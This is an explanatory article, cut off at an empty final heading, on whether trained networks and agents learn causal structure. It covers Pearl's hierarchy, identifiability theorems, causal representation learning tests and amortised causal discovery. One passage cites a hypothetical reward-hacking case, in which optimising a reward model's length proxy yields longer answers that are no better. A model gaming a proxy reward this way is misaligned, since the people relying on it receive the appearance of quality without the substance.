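# Do trained neural networks and agents learn causal structure? The evidence

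## What would count as learning causal structure?

Causal structure is the pattern of what affects what in a system. Two things correlate if they tend to go together, for whatever reason. Machine learning researchers have long argued over whether neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical weights until they fit a set of examples) learn causal structure in training or only correlations. The argument covers networks that only predict, agents that learn from reward (reinforcement learning), and language models, which learn by predicting text.

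The difference between correlation and causation may never matter to a system that only predicts. A forecaster can rely on a falling barometer as a sign of rain without knowing why it works. The difference matters when a system acts. An agent that has learned only that high readings go with dry days can't tell from this that forcing the needle up won't prevent rain. Conditions also change between training and use. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

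### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

Most of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. In an example from Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, weekly exercise affects heart health, and age affects both. An arrow means only that a direct effect is possible, and the effect may be weak. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that a missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct effect at all.

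A structural causal model (SCM) is a causal graph plus a rule for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. For a disease X and a symptom Y, Pearl's simplest rule is y = βx + u, where u covers everything else that affects the symptom. The rule means that the disease affects the symptom and not the reverse, even though the equation can be rearranged to solve for x.

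An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the rule for X with the constant x and leaving every other rule unchanged. Predictions about interventions depend on the other mechanisms working as before. Observational data are records of a system that nobody has intervened on, and interventional data are records taken while someone sets one or more variables. A randomised drug trial yields interventional data because it assigns the drug at random, regardless of the patient's condition.

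A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, if older people exercise less and have weaker hearts, age will make exercise and heart health correlate even if exercise has no effect on the heart.

A collider is the reverse, a common effect of two variables, and selecting cases by it creates a correlation between its causes. Pearl illustrates this with two independent fair coins. If we keep only the tosses with at least one tail, the second coin must be tails whenever the first is heads, but is tails only half the time when the first is tails. The coins are now correlated even though neither influences the other. Controlling for every measured variable is therefore not a reliable way to remove confounding, and Pearl warns that adjusting for some measurements makes the estimate worse.

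### Seeing X and setting X

Take three variables that are each 0 or 1. Z is 1 half the time. X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.8 when Z is 1 and 0.2 when Z is 0, and X does not affect Y. The graph has two arrows, Z → X and Z → Y, so Z is a confounder. A thousand typical cases divide like this:

| | Cases | Cases with Y=1 | Share with Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z=1, X=1 | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |
| Z=1, X=0 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
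| Z=0, X=1 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Z=0, X=0 | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

Of the 500 cases with X=1, 340 have Y=1, so P(Y=1 given X=1) is 340/500, or 0.68. Of the 500 cases with X=0, 160 have Y=1, so P(Y=1 given X=0) is 160/500, or 0.32. These are the correct figures for guessing Y after seeing X, and more data of the same sort will not change them.

If an agent sets X to 1 every time, the rule for X no longer applies, but Z is still 1 half the time and Y still follows Z. So P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Setting X to 0 also gives 0.5. If the agent earns a reward whenever Y equals 1 and relies on the records, it will expect 68 rewards in 100 tries but get about 50, the same as if it had left X alone.

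Since the records include Z, an analyst who has the graph can get the right answer from them without any experiment. The method is to adjust for Z:

1. Split the cases by the value of Z.
2. Within each group, take the cases with X=1 and find the share with Y=1. That is 320/400 = 0.8 where Z is 1, and 20/100 = 0.2 where Z is 0.
3. Average the two shares, weighting each group by its size in the whole population, here 0.5 and 0.5. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

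As a formula:

P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 given X=1, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

This formula differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in its weights. Conditioning on X=1 weights the groups by their shares among the X=1 cases, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Those weights are right for an observer, because seeing X=1 is evidence that Z is 1, but wrong for an agent that sets X, because setting X is no evidence about Z. The formula also works when X affects Y, provided that Z is the only common cause of X and Y.

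That proviso comes from outside the table. Pearl's principle is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as needing assumptions beyond those of association.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. A lever is a variable that an agent can set. In the example, X is a decent proxy for Y but useless as a lever on it, while setting Z to 1 would raise Y to 0.8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a hypothetical case from language models. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, then selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classes this type of failure as causal Goodhart.

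### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three kinds. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing implies about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what happens if somebody acts, such as how sales change if a shop doubles a price. Old sales records do not settle how sales would change, because earlier price rises happened for different reasons and in different market conditions. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

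Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks questions in three ascending levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) and holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. So even perfect experiments leave some counterfactual questions open, since nobody can give a patient a drug and also observe what would have happened to the same patient without it.

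*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug model that gives a different answer at each level. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs in 95% of resistant people and in nobody else. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

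In the records of this population, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, and it looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to people it helps. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived with it. The answer is about 2%, because most resistant patients had received the drug, so nearly all of the untreated patients who died would have died with it too. A trial could measure the 25% and the 40% but not the 2%, which requires knowing how the same patients would have fared both with and without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined.

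Pearl concluded from this ranking in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before, and that any system that only fits observed data stays at the level of association, whatever quantity it optimises. The argument is sound for the systems it describes, but it is less clear how far it applies to others. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) there too. An agent that acts produces its own interventional data. Language models do not act while they learn from text, but that text includes reports of experiments and their results. Pearl's ranking alone is therefore not enough to determine what either kind of system has learned.

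### Five abilities under one name

"Learning causal structure" can mean stating causal facts, calculating with a given causal graph, inferring a graph from data, choosing informative interventions, or acting on the result, and each of these abilities needs its own test.

The ability to state causal facts is the easiest to check, since one can ask a model whether smoking causes cancer and mark the answer, but it is hard to know where a correct answer came from. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) points out that when a language model takes part in a search for causes, a relation it proposes may reflect the dataset, background knowledge from its training text, the wording of the prompt, common scientific belief or plain invention. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys tasks in which a model must judge the effect of an action described in a passage, and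 notes that "intervention" in these tasks refers to the action in the text, not to manipulating the process that generates the data. A good score on such a task is therefore evidence that the model understood the passage, but not that it could have found the relation in a table of numbers.

One can test calculation by giving the system the graph Z → X, Z → Y with the probabilities above and asking for P(Y=1 given do(X=1)). The correct answer is 0.5, and an answer of 0.68 means that the system conditioned on X=1 instead of intervening. A fair test needs many new graphs and numbers, with meaningless variable names so that the system can't rely on remembered facts. It also needs cases where observing X and setting X give different answers, since otherwise a system that only conditions would pass. Passing doesn't show that the system could have found the graph itself, because the examiner supplied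 it.

Suppose the true graph were instead a chain, X → Z → Y, with X equal to 1 half the time and Z matching X in 80% of cases. The table of a thousand cases would be exactly the same, but setting X to 1 would now raise the probability that Y is 1 to 0.68, whereas under the original graph it would stay at 0.5. Even a system with flawless arithmetic couldn't tell from the table which graph is right.

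To show that a system infers causal graphs, an experiment must test it on data from many graphs that it did not see in training, keep those graphs hidden from it, and score it only on what the data can determine. It also matters which component does the inference. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proposes a design in which the language model only answers factual questions about the effects of interventions, and a procedure outside the model selects the graph. If this design finds the right graph, the inference should be credited to the whole system rather than to the language model alone.

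One well-chosen experiment would distinguish the two graphs. Setting X and observing Y works, because Y changes in the chain but not in the other graph. Setting Z and observing X also works. Setting Y can't distinguish the graphs, even with skillful interpretation, because Y affects nothing in either one.

Dasgupta and colleagues built a test that separates choosing experiments from using their results. Their agent faced graphs of five variables, one of them hidden. In a four-step information phase, it could set one visible variable to 5 at each step and observe the other visible ones. In the quiz phase, the environment set a variable to −5, a value the agent had not used, and the agent had to pick the variable that would then have the highest value. In one version the agent chose its own interventions, and in another they were random. If the agent scores better in the first version, it is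 choosing informative experiments. If it scores well in the second, it can draw causal conclusions from experiments it did not choose. Neither score shows whether an agent could do the same task with real-world variables and many possible actions.

An agent can fail to act correctly on the result even when every earlier step has succeeded. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an agent's decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns these into an action. In a grid world described in text, where the optimal moves were known in advance, the paper found a gap between what the model's internal states encoded and what the agent did.

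*PaperGuide* (2026) measured a similar gap on a task with no causal content. A model had to work out a score for each of three options from information in the prompt, then choose one. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, got the scores right in 13.7% of steps, and chose the best option in only 41.6% of those steps. Random choice would give 33%. A model this small and old is a poor guide to current ones, but the same method can be applied to them by recording the judgement and the choice separately and counting how often they agree.

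An agent can also act well without having a causal graph. In the worked example, a bandit learner that tries each lever many times and keeps the one that gives the highest reward would discover that changing X makes no difference to Y and changing Z does, without representing the arrow from Z to X. It has learned the effects of interventions, but only for the levers it has tried. Testing whether it has learned more requires giving the agent a lever or a change of conditions that it has not met.

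## When can hidden causes be recovered from data at all?

Two causal graphs fit the table of a thousand cases in the previous section equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A causal graph is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, it is the only graph that would fit an unlimited amount of the available kind of data.

### When someone has recorded every variable

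Take two recorded variables, X and Y. Both are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A model in which X causes Y fits these data:

Y = 0.6X + noise, where X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.64

Y then has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.6. But a model in which Y causes X fits too:

X = 0.6Y + noise, where Y has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.64

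Means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so both models generate data with the same distribution. More generally, if Y = bX + noise, where X has variance s and the noise has variance t, the reverse model matches when its coefficient is bs/(b²s + t) and its noise variance is st/(b²s + t). The models' predictions differ only for interventions. Setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 1.2 if X causes Y, and leaves it at 0 if Y causes X.

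The tie between the two causal directions depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the effect is linear and the noise has some other distribution, fitting the wrong direction generally leaves noise that still depends on the supposed cause, which reveals the correct direction. But this requires assuming that the effect is linear, because without a restriction on the form of the rule, a model in either direction can fit any two variables.

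With three variables, observational data can rule out some graphs. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y correlate, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of Z. The reversed chain and the graph X ← Z → Y imply the same pattern. In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent overall but become dependent among cases with the same value of Z. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. Two graphs belong to the same class when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

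Even finding the right class of causal graphs requires assuming that separate effects do not cancel out, an assumption called faithfulness. If X raises Y by 0.6 directly and lowers it by 0.6 through Z, X and Y are uncorrelated even though X affects Y by two routes. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the strengths of the effects were random, but a good thermostat is designed to cancel the effect of the weather on room temperature.

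Interventions can determine causal directions that observational data leave unresolved. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2005 result by Eberhardt and colleagues that, in the worst case, determining the graph over d recorded variables requires interventions on d − 1 of them. The same limit applies to a neural network trained to output graphs.

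### When the causes are hidden behind pixels

In all these examples, someone had already chosen the variables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, note that most work on causality starts this way, while machine learning often starts with raw data such as images. The causes of an image include the position of an object and the strength of the light. These are latent variables, which affect the data but are not recorded. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover the latent variables, and the graph that connects them, from raw data. The learner also doesn't know the mixing function, which is the rule that turns latent variables into data.

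Suppose that a set of pictures shows a ball whose height Z₁ and brightness Z₂ vary independently, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new quantities:

W₁ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

This rotates the plane of heights and brightnesses by 45 degrees. W₁ and W₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. W₁ and W₂ therefore have the same distribution as Z₁ and Z₂, and a network can use them as its latents if it rotates them back before drawing the picture. Every picture is as probable under this model as under the true one. But raising W₁ alone makes the ball both higher and dimmer, so W₁ is neither height nor brightness. Any other angle also works, so infinitely many sets of latents fit the pictures.

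*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this rotation to introduce a general proof that no model of this kind is identifiable if the distribution of its latents does not depend on any observed variable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent latents cannot in general be recovered when the mixing function is nonlinear. Comon proved in 1994 that when the mixing is linear, independent latents can be recovered, except for their order and scale, if they are not Gaussian.

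The rotation argument extends to other distributions. One can stretch each latent separately until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result has the original distribution, but every new latent depends on every old one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latents with a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many such sets of mixed latents exist. A learner given only the data returns the same answer whichever set generated it, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

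Locatello and colleagues then tested whether methods in use at the time got round this in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six settings of each method's main parameter, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds (which fix the chance elements of training). All six methods were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Each method added a training penalty that pushes those numbers towards independence. Since the factors behind the images were known, the team could score how well each learned number tracked a single factor.

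On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A user without labels had no good way to find the successful runs, because measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably track the scores. Settings that did best on one data set by one score matched or beat a randomly chosen model 54.9% of the time when tried on another data set with another score.

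The theorem applies to latents and mixing functions with no special structure, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that the right method could exploit. Their experiment is good evidence that these six methods did not reliably exploit such structure.

### What restores identifiability

Khemakhem and colleagues add an observed label for each data point, such as its class or its place in a time series. They assume that the latents are independent of each other given the label, and that their distributions change with it. Suppose a label marks some pictures of the ball as coming from a second camera session, in which height has variance 4 and brightness still has variance 1. The covariance of W₁ and W₂ in that session is ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5, so they are no longer independent given the label, and the assumption rules them out. If the second session had changed only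 the average height, W₁ and W₂ would have stayed independent in both sessions, and the rotation would still fit. This is why the theorem cannot rule out a linear blend of the latents when only averages change.

This result assumes that no latent affects another once the label is given. Squires and colleagues mention the presence of a sink and of a mirror in an image as two factors that are not independent. A label would have to account for all of the dependence between them, for example by naming the type of room. The assumption rules out most of the structure that a learner looking for arrows between latents would want to find.

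With data from interventions, latents can be recovered even when they affect one another. The theorems for this setting require data from several environments, which share a mixing function and differ only by an intervention on a latent. Most require perfect interventions, which cut a latent off from all its causes but may leave it random. The strictest kind is a do-intervention, which fixes the latent at one value.

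Squires and colleagues treat the case in which both the mixing function and the effects among latents are linear. They proved that one perfect intervention on each latent, together with data from the undisturbed system, is enough, and that in the worst case nothing less will do. One of their examples shows why. Z₂ is pure noise, Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, and the learner sees X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. Substituting for Z₁ gives:

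X₁ = −2 × (noise of Z₁) + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2 × (noise of Z₁) − 3Z₂

These are also the equations of a model with two independent latents and different mixing coefficients. Changing the variance of Z₂ can't distinguish the two models, because both then predict the same new data, but intervening on Z₁ can. In the original model, replacing Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1 lowers the variance of X₁ from 20 to 8. In the model with independent latents, no intervention on Z₁ can lower it below 16, because Z₂ alone contributes that much.

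Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow the mixing function to be a polynomial and assume almost nothing about how the latents are distributed or connected. They first show that a learner that must reconstruct the data with a polynomial of the same degree can only recover linear combinations of the true latents. If the mixing function has degree two and a recovered latent were a degree-two function of the true one, the learner's polynomial would produce terms of degree four, which the true mixing function could not match. The learner then uses data in which one latent stayed fixed, and looks for a linear combination that is constant there. Since the other latents still vary in those data, the combination can't contain them, so it must be the fixed latent.

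*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves the most general of these theorems, allowing both the mixing function and the causal rules to take any smooth form. The learner need not know which latent variable each intervention changed. But with more than two latent variables, the proof requires two different interventions on each, and the learner must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable.

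| Result | Assumptions | Data needed | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | One-to-one mixing, possibly with added noise; latents independent given a label | A label that changes the latents' distributions; no interventions | Order; a separate rescaling of each latent; a linear blend if only averages change |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mixing and linear effects | Undisturbed data plus one perfect intervention on each latent | Order, where swapping latents keeps causes before effects |
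| Ahuja and colleagues | One-to-one polynomial mixing; latents vary freely enough | Undisturbed data plus one do-intervention on each latent | Order, shift and scale of each latent |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Smooth, invertible, noise-free mixing; faithfulness; no fine-tuned coincidences | Undisturbed data plus one perfect intervention on each latent | Order, where the graph allows; any smooth rescaling of each latent |
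| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | As for two latents, without the condition on coincidences; known number of latents | Two different perfect interventions on each latent | As for two latents |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the causal graph and the strength of each influence can be recovered, but that no interventional data can determine the scale of each latent, so the learner can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention. Weaker interventions that change a latent's dependence on its causes without cutting it reveal less. With these, Squires and colleagues recover only which latents are upstream of which, and Ahuja and colleagues recover groups of latents that may be mixed together.

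Other results each relax one condition, though all three below still require interventions. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, extend the linear result to systems with more latents than observed variables. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows do-interventions that act on several latents at once, but requires the mixing to be linear. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, do not need to know the number of latents and need at most one intervention on each, but they recover only the graph, in systems where the recorded variables are measurements of hidden ones.

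### Tests of the methods

The methods work when the data follow their assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues scored theirs by the mean correlation between learned and true latents, where 100 is perfect. With polynomial mixing and one intervention on each latent, it scored at least 95. They also tested it on game-engine images of two balls, where the mixing function is not a polynomial. There it scored between 33 and 43 with one intervention on each coordinate, and between 81 and 88 with nine. Scores of about 60 to 80 mean little, because the linear blends from the first step already scored that high in the polynomial tests.

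Different scores of this kind don't always agree on which representations separate the factors, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that each of the usual scores, including mean correlation, fails in at least one common test setting because it relies on assumptions about the latents that papers rarely check.

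*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports the best test on a physical system. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five inputs control it: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The learner receives only camera images and sensor readings, while the researchers know the inputs and choose how they depend on one another. A network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contain enough information. The researchers ran three published methods on the device, and then on a noise-free simulation of it.

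- A contrastive method, which compares undisturbed data with data from an intervention on each input, received 60,000 images. Its mean correlation with the true inputs was 0.89 on the simulation and 0.29 on the real device. On the real data, five runs of the method returned very different graphs.
- A multiview method looks for the causes that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the light colours but not the filter angles, even when one of the measurements was an almost direct reading of the angle. Results on the simulation were about the same.
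- CITRIS, a method for time series that is told which input changed at each step, failed on both. On the real data, its learned latents explained on average 9% of the variation in the inputs they were supposed to match, and up to 62% of the variation in an input they were not.

The contrastive result points to a violated assumption. The method as implemented assumes the mixing function is noise-free, but in the real device the lights flicker and the strength of the noise depends on the filter angles. The other two methods failed even without noise, so Gamella and colleagues also suspect the training procedure. They searched widely over settings and consulted the methods' developers, but could not rule out the choice of network or the amount of data as causes. They also omitted a step of the original CITRIS procedure that uses the true causes to choose among models, because a user wouldn't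 know those causes in practice.

Because the researchers set the inputs themselves, the device tests the assumptions about mixing, not whether real causes obey the assumed kind of causal model. Gamella and colleagues add that only failure is informative, because a method that passed could still fail on a harder system. Three methods are a small sample, but the failures are hard to dismiss because the device is far simpler than a street scene.

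Biological data come closer to the intended use, but their true latents are unknown. Squires and colleagues applied their method to gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 mutations, treating each mutation as an intervention. They therefore had to test the method on data simulated from the fitted model, and it recovered that model from samples of between one million and a hundred million cells.

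Work from this year still relies mainly on constructed data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method that uses data from three environments to decide which of three possible causal structures produced them. It chose correctly in 19 of 20 runs on data simulated from a standard eight-variable network, but did worse when the structures were harder to tell apart. Choosing among three listed structures is a much smaller problem than finding an unknown graph over an unknown number of hidden variables.

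### Ordinary training data

Photographs collected from the web satisfy few of these conditions. They come from different environments, such as countries, seasons and decades, but two countries differ in many latents at once. The cameras may differ too, so the environments need not share a mixing function. Nobody knows how many latents there are. An object hidden behind a wall doesn't affect the picture, so the mixing function isn't one-to-one. And the differences between environments rarely amount to a perfect intervention on a single cause, let alone provide one for every cause.

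So the theorems don't guarantee that a network trained on such data has found the true causes, but they don't prove that it has failed to, either. Their conditions are sufficient for recovering the causes, and the results on necessity concern the worst case with no other source of information. A network's design and training favour some solutions over others, and these preferences may happen to match the world's causal structure. Whether they do is an empirical question that a good fit to the training data can't settle, because latents that blend the true causes fit equally well.

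The impossibility results apply much more directly to a model trained on images than to one trained on text, for two reasons. First, Schölkopf and colleagues remark that the choice of which variables to measure already contains a good deal of prior knowledge, and in text, writers have made that choice. Words like "smoking" and "lung cancer" name variables, so a model doesn't have to extract them from pixels. Second, text contains reports of experiments, which the theorems don't cover because they assume samples from the system itself.

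## Can a network be trained to infer a causal graph from a dataset?

When every relevant variable has been recorded, inferring the causal graph is easier than finding hidden causes, but the number of possible graphs grows quickly, from 25 for three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Classical algorithms run a new search for each dataset. The PC algorithm uses independence tests to rule out arrows, and GES adds and removes arrows one at a time to improve a score for how well the graph fits the data.

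A network can instead learn to take a dataset and output a graph in one step. This is usually called amortised causal discovery, because after one long training run the network can be used quickly many times.

### Training on simulated causal models

Training requires many datasets with known graphs. Real ones are scarce, so researchers simulate them:

1. Draw a random causal graph. One way is to allow arrows only from earlier to later variables, which rules out loops, and then shuffle the order of the variables.
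2. Draw a random rule for each variable, such as the strengths of linear effects and the amount of noise.
3. Run the rules to produce a dataset. In some rows, the simulator can also set one variable from outside and record which one.
4. Give the dataset to the network, which returns a probability for each possible arrow.
5. Compare these probabilities with the true graph, adjust the network's weights, and start again with a new causal model.

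The loss is cross-entropy. If the network assigns probability p to an arrow, the penalty is −ln p when the arrow exists and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. For p = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the arrow exists and 2.30 if it doesn't. If half of the simulated models that would produce a certain dataset contain the arrow, the average penalty is lowest at p = 0.5. In general, the best output is the share of such models that contain the arrow, and a network with unlimited capacity and training would learn exactly this share.

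Training compares the network's graph with the correct one after each attempt. Image classifiers and language models get no such feedback in ordinary training, so success with this method shows that a network can learn to infer graphs, but not that ordinary training teaches it to.

### From pairs of variables to whole graphs

Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, applied the idea to pairs of variables, where the only question is which one is the cause. They turned each dataset into a fixed-length list of numbers describing each variable alone and the two together. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees, not a neural network) on 10,000 simulated pairs, each presented in both orders. On 82 pairs of real measurements with known causal directions, the forest was correct 81.61% of the time, compared with 50%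 for guessing.

However, Lopez-Paz and colleagues had first tuned the simulator so that its data resembled the 82 test pairs, without using the answers. A user who already has the data can do this too, but the result doesn't show how well a classifier trained on a fixed simulator would do on new data.

Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, used a network called CSIvA to infer graphs of 5 to 80 variables. CSIvA consists of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The first takes a table with a row for each variable and a column for each sample, plus an extra row that marks which variable, if any, the simulator set. Its layers alternate between relating the variables within one sample and relating the samples of one variable. The second then predicts whether each possible arrow is in the graph, one at a time, taking its earlier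 predictions into account. The task was too hard to learn from the main loss alone, so an extra loss term trains the first transformer to predict each variable's direct causes and effects. CSIvA could in principle produce graphs with loops, but Ke and colleagues found none when they checked 128 graphs of up to 20 variables in each of several settings.

On new simulated graphs of the same kind as in training, CSIvA made fewer errors than two strong methods that fit each dataset separately, and its lead grew with the size of the graph. Ke and colleagues also tested it on three published networks of 8, 11 and 20 variables, which came from outside the simulator. CSIvA got 3, 5 and 10 arrows wrong, against 5, 9 and 14 for the best rival overall. A graph with no arrows would have 8, 17 and 25 errors. GES made only 4 errors on the smallest network but did worse than the empty graph on the other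 two. Ke and colleagues treat this as a test of transfer to realistic settings, but the data were generated by computer from the published networks, not measured in the real world.

*Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduces AVICI, a network that processes the table in a similar way but predicts all arrows at once. AVICI computes two vectors for each variable, one for its role as a cause and one for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from X to Y depends on how well X's cause vector matches Y's effect vector.

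To discourage loops, Lorch and colleagues penalise the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of arrow probabilities, which is zero only if the arrows with non-zero probability form no loop. With two variables, if X → Y has probability a and Y → X has probability b, the penalty is √(ab), which is zero only if a or b is zero. The penalty therefore discourages assigning 0.5 to each direction, even when the data cannot determine which is correct. It makes loops unlikely but doesn't exclude them.

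Lorch and colleagues trained one copy of AVICI on linear models, one on nonlinear models and one on a simulator of gene activity, using datasets of 2 to 50 variables. They tested each copy on datasets with 30 variables and 1,000 samples, changing the kinds of graph, the strengths of the effects and the noise from those used in training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1.

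| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Simulated genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational data only* | | | |
| PC | 0.338 | 0.421 | 0.061 |
| GES | 0.548 | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| GraN-DAG (neural, fits each dataset) | 0.200 | 0.476 | 0.073 |
| AVICI | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.000 |
| *With interventional data* | | | |
| GIES (GES for interventions) | 0.736 | 0.338 | 0.092 |
| DCDI (neural, fits each dataset) | 0.327 | 0.409 | 0.075 |
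| AVICI | 0.819 | 0.707 | 0.338 |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the older methods. Lorch and colleagues tuned them for each kind of data, and when a method could identify only an equivalence class of graphs, they counted undirected links as correct. AVICI's probabilities were close to the true frequencies, with an average gap of 0.01 to 0.03, smaller than any rival's in the same setting.

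AVICI was still much less accurate when the test data didn't match the training data. On nonlinear data with interventions, its score on another accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.972 to 0.650. The score of zero for simulated genes counts only arrows with a probability above 0.5. AVICI's probabilities still ranked arrows there better than chance, while the older methods were close to random.

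### The simulator supplies the assumptions

Some of these results seem to contradict the theory of identifiability, because trained networks often infer causal directions correctly from observational data without being given any restriction on the causal rules. Lopez-Paz and colleagues hoped that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to write down such restrictions.

The theory still holds because the network's answer depends on the simulator. Suppose two causal models, one with X → Y and one with Y → X, produce the same distribution of data. The data can't distinguish them, so the best output is the proportion in which the simulator drew the two models. If the simulator drew the first nine times as often, the network will give X → Y a probability of 0.9. If it never drew the second, the network will give X → Y a probability of 1, and every test on that simulator's data will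 confirm this answer.

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested this on pairs of variables. One of their examples has two descriptions:

Y = −X + noise, or X = ln(1 + e^(−Y)) + noise

In the first model, X and the noise follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The second model gives exactly the same data if Y and the noise have suitable distributions. If we assume that effects are linear, only the first model fits, so the direction is identifiable. If we also allow curved effects, both models fit.

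Montagna and colleagues trained copies of CSIvA on 15,000 simulated datasets each. Copies trained on only one of the two models identified that model's causal direction, but copies trained on an equal mixture of both were wrong about half the time. No copy did better than chance on linear data with Gaussian noise, where the direction is theoretically undetermined.

They also trained CSIvA on one type of causal rule and tested it on another. Error rates were close to zero when training and test data came from the same type of model, but rose to about 50% when the type of rule was new. Performance on new noise distributions was hard to predict. Training on several types of rule, with the same total number of datasets, reduced errors on linear and nonlinear data from about 50% to about 20%. Training on several noise distributions brought errors below 10% on most of those distributions.

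Broader training might in principle have made the results worse, since a more varied simulator can include rival models that fit the same data. But Montagna and colleagues show that such exact ties are very rare among models whose noise is added before any final distortion, so the Gumbel pair is an artificial case. The remaining difficulty is that a simulator can't cover every noise distribution. Some classical algorithms work for any noise distribution, but only for certain types of rule.

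These experiments cover one architecture, two variables and only observational data. Interventions can determine causal direction without such assumptions, so the criticism applies less to networks that receive interventional data. As *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains, learning causal direction from examples replaces assumptions about identifiability with assumptions about learnability. A user must still judge whether the simulator resembles the system under study.

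### The variance artefact

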